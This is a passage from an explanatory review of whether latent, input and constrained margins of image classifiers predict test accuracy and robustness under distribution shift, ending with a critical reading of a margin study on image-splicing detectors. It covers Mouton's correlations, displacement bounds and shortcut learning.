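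| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 96 | 67–86 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 2 | House numbers | 54 | 70–95 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 4 | CINIC-10 | 96 | 54–68 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 5 | CINIC-10 | 64 | 25–67 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 6 | Flowers | 96 | 58–74 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 7 | Pets | 48 | 45–52 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Clothing | 64 | 90–94 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
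| 9 | CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 84–93 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

Networks with larger hidden margins usually had higher accuracy, and hidden margins were on average much better predictors than input margins. But the correlation depended heavily on the layer. On task 1, it was 0.83 for the last convolutional layer and 0.58 for the first. On task 4, it was 0.11 for the last and 0.80 for the first. The first layer had the best average, but Mouton and colleagues knew this only after comparing the results, so the figure of 0.51 somewhat overstates how well hidden margins predict accuracy.

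In Task 4, Mouton's average of the margins from the first, middle and last convolutional layers had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with test accuracy, but his regression on statistics from the same three layers reached an R² of 0.93 on unseen networks. The margins therefore contained useful information that a plain average mostly lost. A plain sum, as in the forgery study, could lose it in the same way.

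### Ignoring directions in which images don't vary

Input margins are easier to compare between networks than hidden margins, because all the networks in a task share the same input space. Input margins also need no normalisation or choice of layer, so it is puzzling that they predict accuracy so poorly.

Mouton and colleagues suggest that the nearest boundary point often lies in a direction along which real images don't vary. In MNIST, for instance, the pixels at the edge of the image are always black. Changing them slightly might alter a network's answer, but no real digit will contain that change, so a boundary in that direction should not affect accuracy on new digits.

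To compute their constrained margin, they therefore search for the boundary only in directions in which the training images vary a lot, which they find with principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction in which the images vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. They kept between three and eight components per dataset, although most of the images had 3,072 input values.

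The linear formula for the constrained margin divides by the length of the gradient's projection onto the chosen components, instead of the length of the full gradient. In the earlier example, the logit difference was 3a + 4b − 5, with a gradient of (3, 4), and an image at (2, 1) had a margin of 5/5 = 1. If a and b are pixels and real images vary only in a, the projected gradient has length 3 and the constrained margin is 5/3, or about 1.67. This margin is larger because the image can reach the boundary only by changing a.

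The constrained margin raised the average rank correlation to 0.66, from 0.24 for ordinary input margins. It also beat both versions of the hidden margin on six of the eight tasks. Part of its lead came from searching for the boundary more carefully, in small steps and within the range of valid pixel values. With the linear formula alone, the constrained margin averaged 0.58, compared with 0.51 for the first hidden layer. More careful searches had barely improved hidden margins.

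Further checks support the explanation. On task 1, the correlation fell and eventually became negative as Mouton and colleagues moved to components in which the images vary less. As they added more components to the search, the result approached that of the ordinary input margin.

On task 5 the correlation was only 0.23, and even with the best number of components, about 270, it reached only 0.4. On task 1, the relation between margin and accuracy depended on network depth. It was clear among networks with two convolutional layers and among those with six, but it differed between the two groups, so margins from one could not be compared directly with margins from the other.

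The constrained margin is measured in input space, so its success does not show that hidden layers are the right place to measure. It does suggest one reason hidden margins beat ordinary input margins: a trained layer may already suppress some of the directions that don't matter. The constrained margin may be less reliable on shifted data, because its components describe how source images vary, and blur, noise or compression could move an image in directions that the search leaves out.

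### What an average can hide

An average correlation of 0.51 could come from a measure that works moderately well everywhere, or from one that works very well in some conditions and fails in others. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) objects to judging measures by averages for this reason. A measure that captures what makes networks accurate on new data should keep working when conditions change, so the paper argues for testing measures across many conditions and giving weight to the ones where they do worst.

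Mouton compared networks that differed in only one training setting, using margins at the first hidden layer. On task 6, where the overall correlation between margin and accuracy was 0.44, margins ranked the networks perfectly when only weight decay differed. When only dropout differed, the average correlation was −0.53, so larger margins tended to go with lower accuracy. The correlation for weight decay also varied widely across tasks, from above 0.9 on tasks 2, 6 and 9 to below 0.3 on tasks 1, 4, 7 and 8. Mouton concluded that how well margins predict accuracy depends more on the architecture and dataset than on any particular setting.

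The competition's scoring partly addresses the objection, because it keeps the lowest result over all choices of two settings. But the organisers then averaged the scores over tasks, which can conceal a failure on a whole task. For example, the blended-image margins averaged 13.9 on the hidden tasks despite scoring only 1.5 on task 8.

An average may also be what a user needs. Someone choosing from a mixed set of networks cares about how often the choice will be right, and may not mind if the measure fails when only dropout differs. But the average is a useful guide only if the new set resembles the sets that were averaged. That condition is hard to meet for hidden margins, since the correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.80 over just eight tasks.

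Some failures may also have occurred because test accuracy varied too little. Mouton suspects this for tasks 7 and 8, where it varied by only seven and three points, respectively. That is probably part of the explanation, but constrained margins still reached a correlation of 0.60 on task 8, so the differences in accuracy there were large enough for a better measure to detect.

### Sensitivity to small changes in training

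More recently, Zhang and Louis (2025) have argued in *Position* that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile, because a minor change to the training procedure can alter them enormously while barely affecting test error.

Their main example is the path norm. To compute it, you multiply the sizes of the weights, or their squares, along each route from a network's input to its output, then add up the products. They trained ResNet-50s on small images of clothing with two standard algorithms, SGD with momentum and Adam. The path norm was about 100,000 for the smallest training sets with SGD, but near 0.1 with Adam at the same learning rate. Reducing Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between 100,000 and a million. Dividing the path norm by a margin did not remove these differences. In another experiment, the path norm kept rising long after the network reached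 100% training accuracy.

Zhang and Louis report that normalised and margin-based measures also showed trends that reversed after mild changes to training. This is their response to the claim that better measures, including those that use a whole distribution of margins, as Jiang and colleagues did, have already solved this problem. However, their main experiments did not measure distances to the boundary in latent space and so do not settle whether hidden margins are fragile.

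There are reasons to expect hidden margins to be more stable than the path norm. A network can keep increasing its logits after it has classified every training image correctly. If all the logits double, their gradients also double, so the margin at a hidden layer stays the same. Normalising the margins also cancels a change in the scale of a whole layer. Zhang and Louis recommend measures with this kind of invariance. But hidden margins can still vary with a network's width. Mouton's wider MNIST networks had smaller normalised margins, even though they were more accurate.

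Zhang and Louis also want measures to reflect how difficult the data are. Jiang and colleagues trained the same ResNet on both of their datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Test accuracy was 61% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on CIFAR-100, and the hidden margins were larger on CIFAR-10 at every layer they measured. The margins therefore reflected difficulty in this simple comparison, but it covers only one pair of networks.

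Zhang and Louis treat it as a fault when a measure varies between networks with the same test accuracy. The standard they propose suits matched data better than shifted data, because the hypothesis about shift is that margins can separate networks whose source accuracy is the same. A margin score that followed source accuracy perfectly would be of little use for this purpose, since anyone with spare labelled source images can measure source accuracy directly. Hidden margins follow source accuracy only loosely. The variation that source accuracy does not explain could be noise, or it could reflect how the networks will behave after a shift, and only tests on shifted data can distinguish the two.

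## Why might large margins protect against a shift, and when does the reasoning fail?

Simon de Kergunic and colleagues argued informally that a shift can move samples across a nearby boundary. The argument becomes exact when each target image is a changed version of a source image with the same label, such as a blurred or compressed copy. At any layer, the change moves the image's representation from h to h′, and the distance ‖h′ − h‖ is called the displacement.

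The exact margin is the distance from h to the nearest point where the correct class ties with another class. If the network classifies the original image correctly and the displacement from h to h′ is smaller than this margin, the network also classifies the changed image correctly. The logits change continuously along the straight line from h to h′, so the prediction can't change without passing through a tie, and the line is too short to reach one. This holds at every layer, however curved the boundary is.

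### From one image to a bound on target error

Let m be an image's signed margin, which is negative if the network misclassifies the original. Let D be the displacement and r any threshold. If m is greater than r and D is at most r, the displacement is smaller than the margin, so the network gets the changed image right. An error on the target therefore requires either m ≤ r or D > r. The probability that at least one of these happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities:

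target error ≤ P(m ≤ r) + P(D > r)

Suppose 30% of images have a signed margin of at most 0.5, and the shift moves 10% of images further than 0.5. Target error is then at most 40%. The 30% includes the images that the network misclassified before the shift. If those make up 16% of the source, the source-target gap is at most 24 points.

The inequality holds for every r, so the best bound comes from the threshold with the lowest sum. If 55% of images have a signed margin of at most 1, and 2% move by more than 1, a threshold of 1 gives a bound of 57%, which is worse than 40%.

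Even the best threshold usually overstates the error, because some images with small margins barely move and others move away from the boundary or parallel to it. Direction matters a great deal in latent spaces with many dimensions. Near a flat boundary, only the part of the displacement perpendicular to the boundary can change the answer. For a random direction in 256 dimensions, that part is typically about 1/√256, or one sixteenth, of the displacement's length. A representation could therefore move ten times its margin and probably stay on the correct side.

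Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show how much the direction of a shift matters in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 photographs with a line added to the third colour channel of every image, whatever its class. Making the line brighter at test time cut accuracy by at least 27%. A random Gaussian change did not cause a failure, which they attribute to its not lining up with the network's learned weights. In a control experiment, they removed the photograph from the third channel and left only the line, and brightening it had no effect because the channel held nothing useful for the network to learn.

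Cartoons and sketches are not edited copies of source photographs, so we have to choose how to pair them. Any pairing works if the two images in each pair have the same label and the source and target have the same mix of classes. The smallest average displacement any pairing can achieve is called a Wasserstein distance, and *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016) uses distances of this kind to bound target error. If the average displacement is 0.05, at most 0.05/0.5 = 10% of images can move further than 0.5. But cartoon dogs may be so far from every photographed dog that this bound exceeds 100%.

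### The displacement is unknown

An image is safe if its margin is larger than its displacement, but we can measure only the margin from source data. Suppose one network has typical margins of 2, and compression moves its representations by 3. Another has typical margins of 1, but the same compression moves its representations by only 0.5. The condition guarantees that typical images are safe for the second network but not for the first, even though the first has larger margins.

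Normalisation doesn't solve this, because it divides a network's margins and displacements by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. Ranking networks by normalised margin therefore assumes that a shift causes similar normalised displacements in all of them. Someone who knew which processing to expect could apply it to source images and measure the displacement, but they would have labels for those images and could measure accuracy directly.

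The displacement also changes from layer to layer. If each of four layers stretches a small change threefold, a displacement of 0.1 in the pixels grows to 8.1. This doesn't matter if the margins grow by the same factor, but a layer may stretch the direction of the shift more than the directions that lead to the boundary. For example, an image with an input margin of 2 is safe from a blur that moves it by 1. But if its margin at a later layer is 4 and its displacement there is 10, the inequality at that layer doesn't guarantee its safety.

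A layer that averages neighbouring activations may instead almost remove fine noise, so that a large displacement in the pixels becomes a small one in latent space. This is a good reason to measure margins at hidden layers, but it implies that the most useful layer to measure depends on the shift.

This reasoning requires exact margins. In the earlier example, where the linear formula gave 4 for a true margin of 3, a displacement of 3.5 towards the boundary would change the answer despite being smaller than the approximate margin. A search such as DeepFool can also overestimate the margin. The inequality can therefore explain why approximate margins might predict accuracy after a shift, but it gives no guarantee for a network when its margins are only approximate.

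### Disturbing every layer at once

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, proposed a margin that takes all the layers into account. Their all-layer margin allows a small disturbance at each layer, which then passes through the rest of the network along with everything else. If fᵢ is the function that layer i computes and δᵢ is the disturbance there, the disturbed activations are

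h₁ = f₁(x) + δ₁‖x‖, and hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + δᵢ‖hᵢ₋₁‖ for later layers

The all-layer margin is the smallest value of √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₖ‖²) for which the disturbances δ₁, …, δₖ to the network's layers make it misclassify the image. The margin is zero if the network misclassifies the image without any disturbance. Multiplying each disturbance by the length of the previous layer's activations keeps the layers on comparable scales.

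The definition of the all-layer margin includes disturbances to only one layer, so the margin can't exceed any layer's latent margin divided by the norm of the activations that feed that layer. A small margin at one layer is therefore enough to make the all-layer margin small, even if the margins at other layers are large.

For networks that classify every training image correctly, Wei and Ma proved a bound that, apart from logarithmic factors and a small extra term, has the form

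test error ≲ (C₁ + … + Cₖ)/√n × √(average of 1/m²)

Here n is the number of training images, m is an image's all-layer margin, and Cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i, which depends on the size of the layer's weights. The bound sums these complexities, whereas many earlier bounds grew exponentially with depth.

Small margins dominate the average of 1/m². If two images have margins of 1 and 0.1, the average is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5. Raising the larger margin to 10 lowers the average only to about 50, but raising the smaller one to 0.2 lowers it to 13. By contrast, large margins contribute most to the margin score in the forgery study, which is a sum of powers.

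This bound applies to matched data. Wei and Ma also proved a bound that holds under the worst change within a chosen neighbourhood of each new source image. This second bound requires the network to classify every training image correctly under every change in the neighbourhood. It would cover a mild blur that always stays within the neighbourhood, but whoever applies it has to choose the neighbourhood without knowing the shift.

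The all-layer margin is hard to compute exactly. Wei and Ma first estimate it with a linear approximation, much like the one used for latent margins, and call the result "imprecise and non-rigorous". To get a proof, they add terms that limit how quickly the network's gradients can change around the image. The usual formula for latent margins has no such terms.

### Bounds that use target images

Domain adaptation is the problem of learning from labelled source images and unlabelled target images. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, proved that a network's target error is at most the sum of three quantities:

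target error ≤ source margin loss + discrepancy + λ

The margin here is half the difference between the true class's score and the highest other score. The margin loss is 1 for a misclassified image, 0 for an image whose margin reaches a chosen threshold, and between 0 and 1 for the rest. The discrepancy measures how much more another classifier of the same type could disagree with the network on the target than on the source. The last term, λ, is the lowest total margin loss that any one classifier of that type could achieve on the source and target together. If the three terms are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05, the bound is their sum, 40%.

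Larger source margins can reduce only the margin loss, not the discrepancy or λ. Estimating the discrepancy requires unlabelled target images, and λ depends on target labels. The margin is also a difference between output scores, so doubling all the logits doubles the margin without moving the decision boundary.

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound that takes the hidden layers into account. The bound applies to a method in which a classifier trained on the source assigns provisional labels to target images. A new network then learns to predict those labels and to give the same answer for slightly altered copies of each image.

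Their main assumption is that the classes are well connected. For any sufficiently small set of target images from one class, the images in its neighbourhood must be at least c times as common as the set itself, where c is greater than 3. The provisional labels must also be wrong for less than a third of each class. Correctly labelled neighbours can then outweigh the errors. If c is 5, the provisional labels are wrong for 20% of each class, and the classes don't come close to one another, the new network's error is at most 2/(5 − 1) × 20% = 10%.

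To apply this to a finite training set, Wei and colleagues count how many target images have an all-layer margin below a chosen threshold, so nobody can compute the bound before the target data arrive. Neither this result nor the one by Zhang and colleagues shows that latent margins on source images predict target accuracy.

*Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound closer to the displacement argument. It divides the input space into cells within which the network's loss varies little. A shift that only moves images within their cells adds nothing to the bound's term for the distance between source and target. However, the bound depends on how much the loss varies within each cell and includes no margin term.

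### The widest margin can follow a shortcut

For example, a training set might have two classes, with points labelled y = 1 at (1, 3) and points labelled y = −1 at (−1, −3). The sign of the first coordinate always matches the label, while the sign of the second, a shortcut feature, matches it only in the source data.

The boundary with the largest margin is perpendicular to the line between the two points. Its classifier outputs the sign of x₁ + 3x₂, and each point is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 from the boundary. A classifier that uses only x₁ has a margin of 1. If the classes are equally common, the total variation is 1 + 9 = 10, so the normalised margins are 1.00 and 0.32. Both classifiers are right on every source image.

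Suppose the shortcut reverses in the target, so the points are at y(1, −3). For the class y = 1, the wide-margin classifier computes 1 − 9 = −8, which has the wrong sign. It also gets the other class wrong, while the classifier that uses only x₁ classifies every point correctly.

This is consistent with the displacement inequality, which guarantees nothing for either classifier because every point moves by 6, more than either margin. But the example shows that the ratio of margin to displacement can rank classifiers wrongly. The ratio is 0.53 for the classifier that fails and 0.17 for the one that succeeds. The latter succeeds because the shift runs parallel to its boundary.

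The wide margin helps under a different shift. If a corruption changes the first coordinate from 1 to −1 and leaves the shortcut intact, the wide-margin classifier computes −1 + 9 = 8 and is still right, while the other classifier is always wrong. Both shifts preserve the labels, and nothing in the source data indicates which will occur.

### Exceptions don't always help

Most real training sets contain some exceptions to the shortcut, such as a few cows on beaches. Adding exceptions at y(1, −3) to the example would solve the problem, because the wide-margin classifier would get them wrong and the classifier that uses only x₁ would then have the largest margin. Yet networks often rely on shortcuts even when the training data contain exceptions, which Nagarajan and colleagues treat as a puzzle.

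Part of their explanation is that the exceptions may be too easy to classify. Suppose they are at y(20, −3), where the first coordinate is unusually strong. The wide-margin classifier computes 20 − 9 = 11 for them, so they are 11/3.16 = 3.48 from its boundary. This is farther than the ordinary images, so the exceptions don't affect which boundary has the largest margin. The classifier is now right on every training image but still wrong on a new image at y(1, −3).

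Exceptions tend to be easy in this sense because there are few of them, and a small set usually contains fewer hard images than a large one. Nagarajan and colleagues checked this with linear classifiers on handwritten digits and on two classes of CIFAR-10. They measured how large the weights had to be for every training image to score at least 1 on the correct side. Larger training sets needed larger weights, which means their margins were smaller.

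They then proved a bound on how heavily the maximum-margin classifier uses the shortcut. Let q be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions without the shortcut, divided by the size needed to classify the whole training set without it. If the shortcut is always +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies, apart from small corrections,

1 − 2√q ≤ w ≤ 1/q − 1

When q is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers a score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an image with a score of 1. When q is 0.95, the weight is at most about 0.05, so the classifier hardly uses the shortcut. The theorem applies to linear classifiers on data where the other features fully determine the label.

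A residual network behaved similarly. Nagarajan and colleagues drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 images and made the pattern match the class in half of the training images. When the pattern no longer matched the class, the network's accuracy fell by roughly 10% or more.

They also found that a classifier can use a shortcut because training stops too soon. In an example where 90% of the training images lie at y(1, 1) and the rest at y(1, −1), with y as the label, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the second coordinate, which is the shortcut. Gradient descent, the usual training method, eventually approaches this classifier, but very slowly. By their formula, the weight on the shortcut is 17% of the weight on the first coordinate after 1,000 units of training time, and still 8% after a million.

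In this case, which classifier has the larger margin depends on the summary statistic. Under the maximum-margin classifier, every image has a margin of 1. When the shortcut's weight is 17% of the other weight, the 90% of images that follow the shortcut have margins of 1.15, and the exceptions have margins of 0.82. This second classifier relies more on the shortcut and has a smaller minimum margin but a larger median, so a score based on the median would rank it higher.

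Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether this also affects neural networks. They trained some networks on balanced data and others on the same data plus extra copies of the images that followed the shortcut, so that these images outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The copies don't change which boundary has the largest margin, but the networks trained with them were more vulnerable when the shortcut changed, both on digits and on CIFAR-10.

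### Memorising the exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the preference for large margins is a cause of shortcut learning. Their simplest experiment used 1,000 training samples with 300 coordinates each. One coordinate was the label, +1 or −1. Another was a shortcut, +10 or −10, whose sign matched the label in 90% of samples. The other 298 were random noise.

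A linear classifier trained in the usual way reached 100% accuracy on these samples. Its accuracy was below 40% on target data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, even though one coordinate predicted the label perfectly. It was right on about 90% of new samples that followed the shortcut and about 30% of those that didn't.

The classifier had used the shortcut for most of the training samples and memorised the noise in the exceptions. Adding one exception's noise to the weights raises that exception's score by about 298, the sum of 298 squared noise values, but typically changes any other sample's score by only about √298, or 17. The classifier can therefore correct the exceptions without spoiling its answers on the other samples. Using the shortcut and memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights than relying mainly on the correct coordinate, because the shortcut's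 values are ten times larger, and smaller weights mean a larger margin.

Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the correct coordinate when there are few enough exceptions, enough noise coordinates and a large enough shortcut. Its accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%. An earlier analysis had concluded that ordinary training learns only the correct feature, but Puli and colleagues point out that the data in that analysis contained no noise to memorise.

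They also criticise the theory of Nagarajan and colleagues, arguing that a positive weight on the shortcut doesn't necessarily cause errors. They give an example of a classifier that has such a weight and is still right on all of the test data. They add that the earlier theory concerns classifiers with more weights than training samples, whereas their own result also holds for classifiers with fewer weights than samples.

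### Equal margins instead of large ones

Puli and colleagues propose making the margins equal across training samples. In their linear task, if there are more samples than coordinates and every training sample has the same margin, the classifier must use only the correct coordinate, because relying on the shortcut would give the exceptions different margins from the rest. This works only if the training data include exceptions. In the example with points only at y(1, 3), each classifier already gives every point the same margin, so equal margins can't distinguish the two classifiers.

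For larger tasks, they used margin control, their name for training losses that reward higher scores up to a threshold and penalise scores above it. They tested four such losses, one of them from earlier research by others, on three datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the shortcut is the background. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments and the shortcut is mentions of identity groups.

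The table gives accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, which equals accuracy on a target that contains only that group. The other two methods in the table, Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, first train an ordinary network to help identify the exceptions. "Labelled" means the researchers chose the training settings using validation data with the shortcut labelled, and "unlabelled" means they chose them without those labels. The ranges cover the four margin-control losses.

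| Method | CelebA, labelled | Waterbirds, labelled | CivilComments, labelled | CelebA, unlabelled | Waterbirds, unlabelled | CivilComments, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 71.7 | 69.9 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 53.4 |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| Margin control | 79.4–82.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 67.8–69.9 | 70.3–76.7 | 74.5–78.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

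Margin control beat ordinary training in every column, and its advantage over the other two methods was clearest without shortcut labels. Each figure is an average of only two runs. Ordinary training on CelebA varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points in the labelled setting, so the size of the improvement there is uncertain. The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on CelebA also changed by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of these settings keep the margins from growing, and so act like margin control.

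These results are weaker evidence against latent margins than they may seem. Puli and colleagues controlled the output score, and a network can lower all its scores without moving its boundary, so their experiments don't show whether margin control made distances in latent space larger or smaller. The theorems do apply to distances, since a point's distance from a linear classifier's boundary is its score divided by the norm of the weights, but they compare classifiers on one fixed set of features. Two deep networks can learn different features, and one that ignores the shortcut might still separate the classes widely using other features.

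### Which shifts the argument covers

The displacement argument works best for mild processing and corruption, where each target image is an altered copy of a source image. The displacement may then be smaller than the margin, and noise-like changes rarely point directly at the boundary. The argument is weaker for changes of style, because the displacements are probably large and are unknown in advance. Margins might still predict accuracy on sketches or cartoons, but this argument wouldn't explain why. If the network relies on a shortcut whose relation to the label reverses in the target data, larger margins may even go with lower accuracy.

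A shift that looks like simple processing can also act like a reversed shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a residual network to distinguish cats from dogs in tinted photographs. The tint was unrelated to the label, but all but about 20 of the 18,000 training images were bluish. When every test image was greenish, accuracy fell by at least about 20%. They suggest that the network had learned to use the difference between the blue and green channels, which is a scaled copy of the photograph and has the opposite sign in a greenish image. Accuracy fell less when 10% of the training images were greenish.

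Forgery detectors could have a similar weakness. Simon de Kergunic and colleagues studied shifts caused by denoising, sharpening and compression, the kind of processing the argument covers best. But these operations directly change an image's noise, which their detectors use to find traces of forgery.

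## What happened when margins were tested on image-forgery detectors?

Splicing means cutting an object out of one photograph and pasting it into another. Simon de Kergunic and colleagues trained 200 networks to recognise spliced images, then compared the networks' latent margins with the accuracy they lost on processed images. This experiment is the main direct test of latent margins on shifted data. *Maximiser la marge pour une détection robuste des photomontages* (Simon de Kergunic, Abecidan and colleagues, 2025) is a later, shorter account of it in French.

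### Detecting noise instead of objects

Photographs contain faint noise that depends on the camera and on later processing. A pasted object keeps the noise from its source photograph, so a detector can look for an area whose noise differs from its surroundings. Processing the finished forgery makes this difference harder to detect. For example, if the noise has a typical size of 4 in the background and 2 in the pasted object, denoising might reduce these to 1 and 0.8, shrinking the difference from 2 to 0.2. Processing can also make neighbouring pixels depend on each other in both areas.

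An ordinary convolutional network tends to learn what a picture shows, which is little help in finding a forgery. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Universal Image Manipulation Detection Using a New Convolutional Layer*, Bayar and Stamm (2016) therefore designed a first layer that suppresses image content. Each filter predicts a pixel from its neighbours and outputs the error. The filter's central weight is −1, and its other weights add up to 1. Training can change those other weights, but the training program reapplies the constraint after every step (*MVSS-Net*, 2021).

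For example, a 3 by 3 filter might give each of the eight neighbours a weight of 1/8 and subtract the centre pixel. On a plain wall where every pixel is 100, the filter outputs 8 × 100/8 − 100 = 0. If noise raises the centre pixel to 104, it outputs −4. Brightening the whole wall by 50 changes neither result. The layer therefore removes most of the picture and passes on noise, but it also passes on sharp edges because they produce large errors.

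Bayar and Stamm's detector recognised several kinds of editing with an average accuracy of 99.10%. Its later layers are ordinary convolutions, max pooling (which keeps only the largest activation in each small area) and fully connected layers. Simon de Kergunic and colleagues chose it because it is simple, popular and relies on noise. Jiang and colleagues had studied networks that recognised objects, so a link between margins and accuracy might not have held for this detector.

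### One source and twenty targets

The images came from *DEFACTO*, a public collection of forgeries that Mahfoudi, Tajini and colleagues generated automatically from photographs on Flickr. It includes 105,000 spliced images. A program can't easily match the viewpoint and lighting of two photographs, so they pasted only objects that look much the same in any setting, such as sports balls. They also refined the objects' outlines, because a network might otherwise learn to look for badly cut edges.

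Simon de Kergunic and colleagues used half of the spliced images for the source and half for the targets, and cut them into patches of 128 by 128 pixels. A patch counted as spliced if pasted material covered 10% to 40% of it. Outside that range, a detector may have too little of one kind of noise to compare with the other. They added an equal number of untouched patches, so random guessing would be right half the time. This gave them about 20,000 patches for training and 7,000 for each test.

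The source patches had no further processing. Each of the 20 targets used a different combination of denoising and sharpening settings, applied to the whole images before they were cut into patches. All 20 ended with JPEG compression at quality 70 out of 100. The targets had similar content, so differences between them come from the processing.

These targets cover only shifts caused by processing, and they leave out some types of processing, such as resizing, which the researchers list among the operations that disturb detectors. The researchers also chose the 20 combinations partly because these caused large drops in accuracy, so the drops don't show how much accuracy a detector would typically lose in practice.

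They also didn't test a change of dataset, which can be a severe shift for this detector. Mahfoudi and colleagues trained it on another forensic collection and tested how well it located forged pixels in their own. It had an F1 score of 0.405, where 1 means finding every forged pixel with no false alarms. The best of the eight methods they compared scored 0.544.

### The same source accuracy, different target accuracy

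The study begins with three copies of the detector that differed only in their random seed, which determines the initial weights and other random choices in training. Each copy classified 84% of new source patches correctly, but their average accuracies on the 20 targets were 72%, 74% and 66%.

The 8-point difference between the best and worst detectors is too large to be an accident of which patches were in the test. If the 7,000 patches were independent, the standard error of an accuracy near 70% would be about half a point. Patches from the same photograph are not fully independent, so the true error is somewhat larger, but still far smaller than 8 points.

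The hypothesis suggests that the weakest of the three detectors should have the smallest margins, but Simon de Kergunic and colleagues don't report them.

They looked for the link in a larger set instead. They trained the detector with five kinds of normalisation, two kinds of pooling, five levels of dropout and four batch sizes (the number of patches the network processes before each update of its weights). This gives 200 combinations, the same as the number of training runs, so they apparently trained each combination once. All 200 runs used the same seed, 22. Jiang and colleagues had trained each of their combinations two or three times.

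### What the margins showed

Across the 200 runs, detectors with higher source accuracy had larger source-target gaps. Simon de Kergunic and colleagues believe that a detector learns more of the source's peculiarities as training goes on. They advise against training for too long when analysts don't know how the images they will examine have been processed. However, they compared different detectors' final accuracies and did not track any one detector's gap during training.

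Arithmetic would also lead us to expect some of this pattern. Suppose processing halves every detector's advantage over guessing. More accurate detectors then have larger gaps because they start with a larger advantage. A detector with a source accuracy of 84% would fall to 67%, a gap of 17 points, while one with 76% would fall to 63%, a gap of 13.

The researchers kept only the 138 detectors with a source accuracy of at least 75%, to exclude those that had small gaps only because they had learned little. They calculated each detector's M₁ (the sum of its margin statistics) and M₂ (the sum of their squares). Pairing each detector's margin score with its 20 gaps, one per target, gives 138 × 20 = 2,760 pairs.

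They presented these pairs as quantile plots. After rescaling the margin scores, they slid a window of width 0.1 along the scale in steps of 0.01. At each step, they calculated the quartiles and the 90th percentile of the gaps for all pairs in the window. The gaps generally became smaller as the margin score increased, and the trend was clearer for M₂ than for M₁.

The curves probably look smoother than the data justify, because neighbouring windows share nine tenths of their range. A window may also contain very few detectors. One with only three detectors still has 60 pairs, but its quartiles depend almost entirely on those three.

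For M₁, the trend reversed at the top of the scale, where larger margins went with slightly larger gaps. This could be chance if few detectors scored that high. But it matters to anyone using the score to choose a detector, since the one with the largest margin is at the top of the scale.

The better result for M₂ is slightly at odds with the idea that samples close to the boundary are the ones at risk, because squaring gives more weight to samples far from it. M₂ may still work better because detectors with a long tail of large margins also have fewer samples near the boundary, but the study doesn't test this.

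### The first and last layers

The reversal led the researchers to calculate M₁ separately for each layer. Detectors with larger margins in the first or last layer had clearly smaller gaps, but there was no such link for margins in the layers between.

They suggest a separate reason for each result. Early layers usually extract general features, so a wide margin there on source patches should remain wide on target patches. The last layer is the most specialised, so if its margins are narrow, the noise added by processing can easily cause errors. The intermediate layers only prepare for the final separation, so they don't have to separate the classes in their own latent spaces.

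These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. If the first layer can matter because it is general and the last because it is specialised, similar reasoning could probably have explained almost any pattern. The researchers also didn't test the explanations, for example by checking whether detectors with wide first-layer margins on the source kept those margins on the targets.

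This detector's design may be part of the reason. Its first layer outputs the prediction errors, so a margin there measures how much the noise would have to change before the detector's answer changed. Denoising, sharpening and compression all change that noise. The first layer of a network that recognises objects has no such role, so the same result might not appear there.

The last-layer margin may be a rescaled difference between the two logits, which is a common measure of a network's confidence. The French version calls the last layer fc3, presumably the third fully connected layer. If its output is the two logits, the boundary in its latent space is the line where they are equal, and the distance to that line is exactly |f₁ − f₂|/√2. In that case, the last-layer result would show that detectors with relatively large logit differences on the source lose less accuracy, but it would reveal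 little about the geometry of hidden layers.

### How much evidence is in 2,760 pairs?

Simon de Kergunic and colleagues describe the correlation between margins and gaps as strong, but neither version of the study gives a correlation coefficient. The quantile plots show the direction of the trend, but not how often, given two detectors, the one with the larger margin would be more robust, which someone choosing between them needs to know.

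The number of pairs also makes the sample seem larger than it is. The 20 pairs from one detector all have the same margin score, and their gaps are likely to be similar. In the comparison of seeds, each detector's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 points across the 20 targets, whereas the averages of the three detectors differed by up to 8 points. The targets may have had such similar effects because of their shared JPEG compression.

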